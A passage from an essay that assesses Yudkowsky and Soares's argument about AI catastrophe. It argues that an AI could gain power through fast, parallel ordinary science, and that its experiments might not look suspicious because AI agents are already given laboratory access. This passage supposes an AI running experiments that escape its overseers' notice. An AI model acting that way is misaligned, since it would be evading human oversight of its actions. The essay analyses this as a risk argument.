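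Yudkowsky and Soares can give up the untested device and the apple and still have a serious argument. That argument would rest on the second and third rows, where an AI does ordinary science much faster than people do, with thousands of copies working in parallel and far fewer wasted experiments. Kelly's essay allows for that kind of progress, and Amodei expects it in biology within a decade. None of the failed theories of physics counts against it. The AI's tests might not look suspicious either, because people already give AI systems access to laboratories for good reasons. Anthropic, for example, is working with research institutes to connect AI agents to scientific instruments and have them help design experiments.
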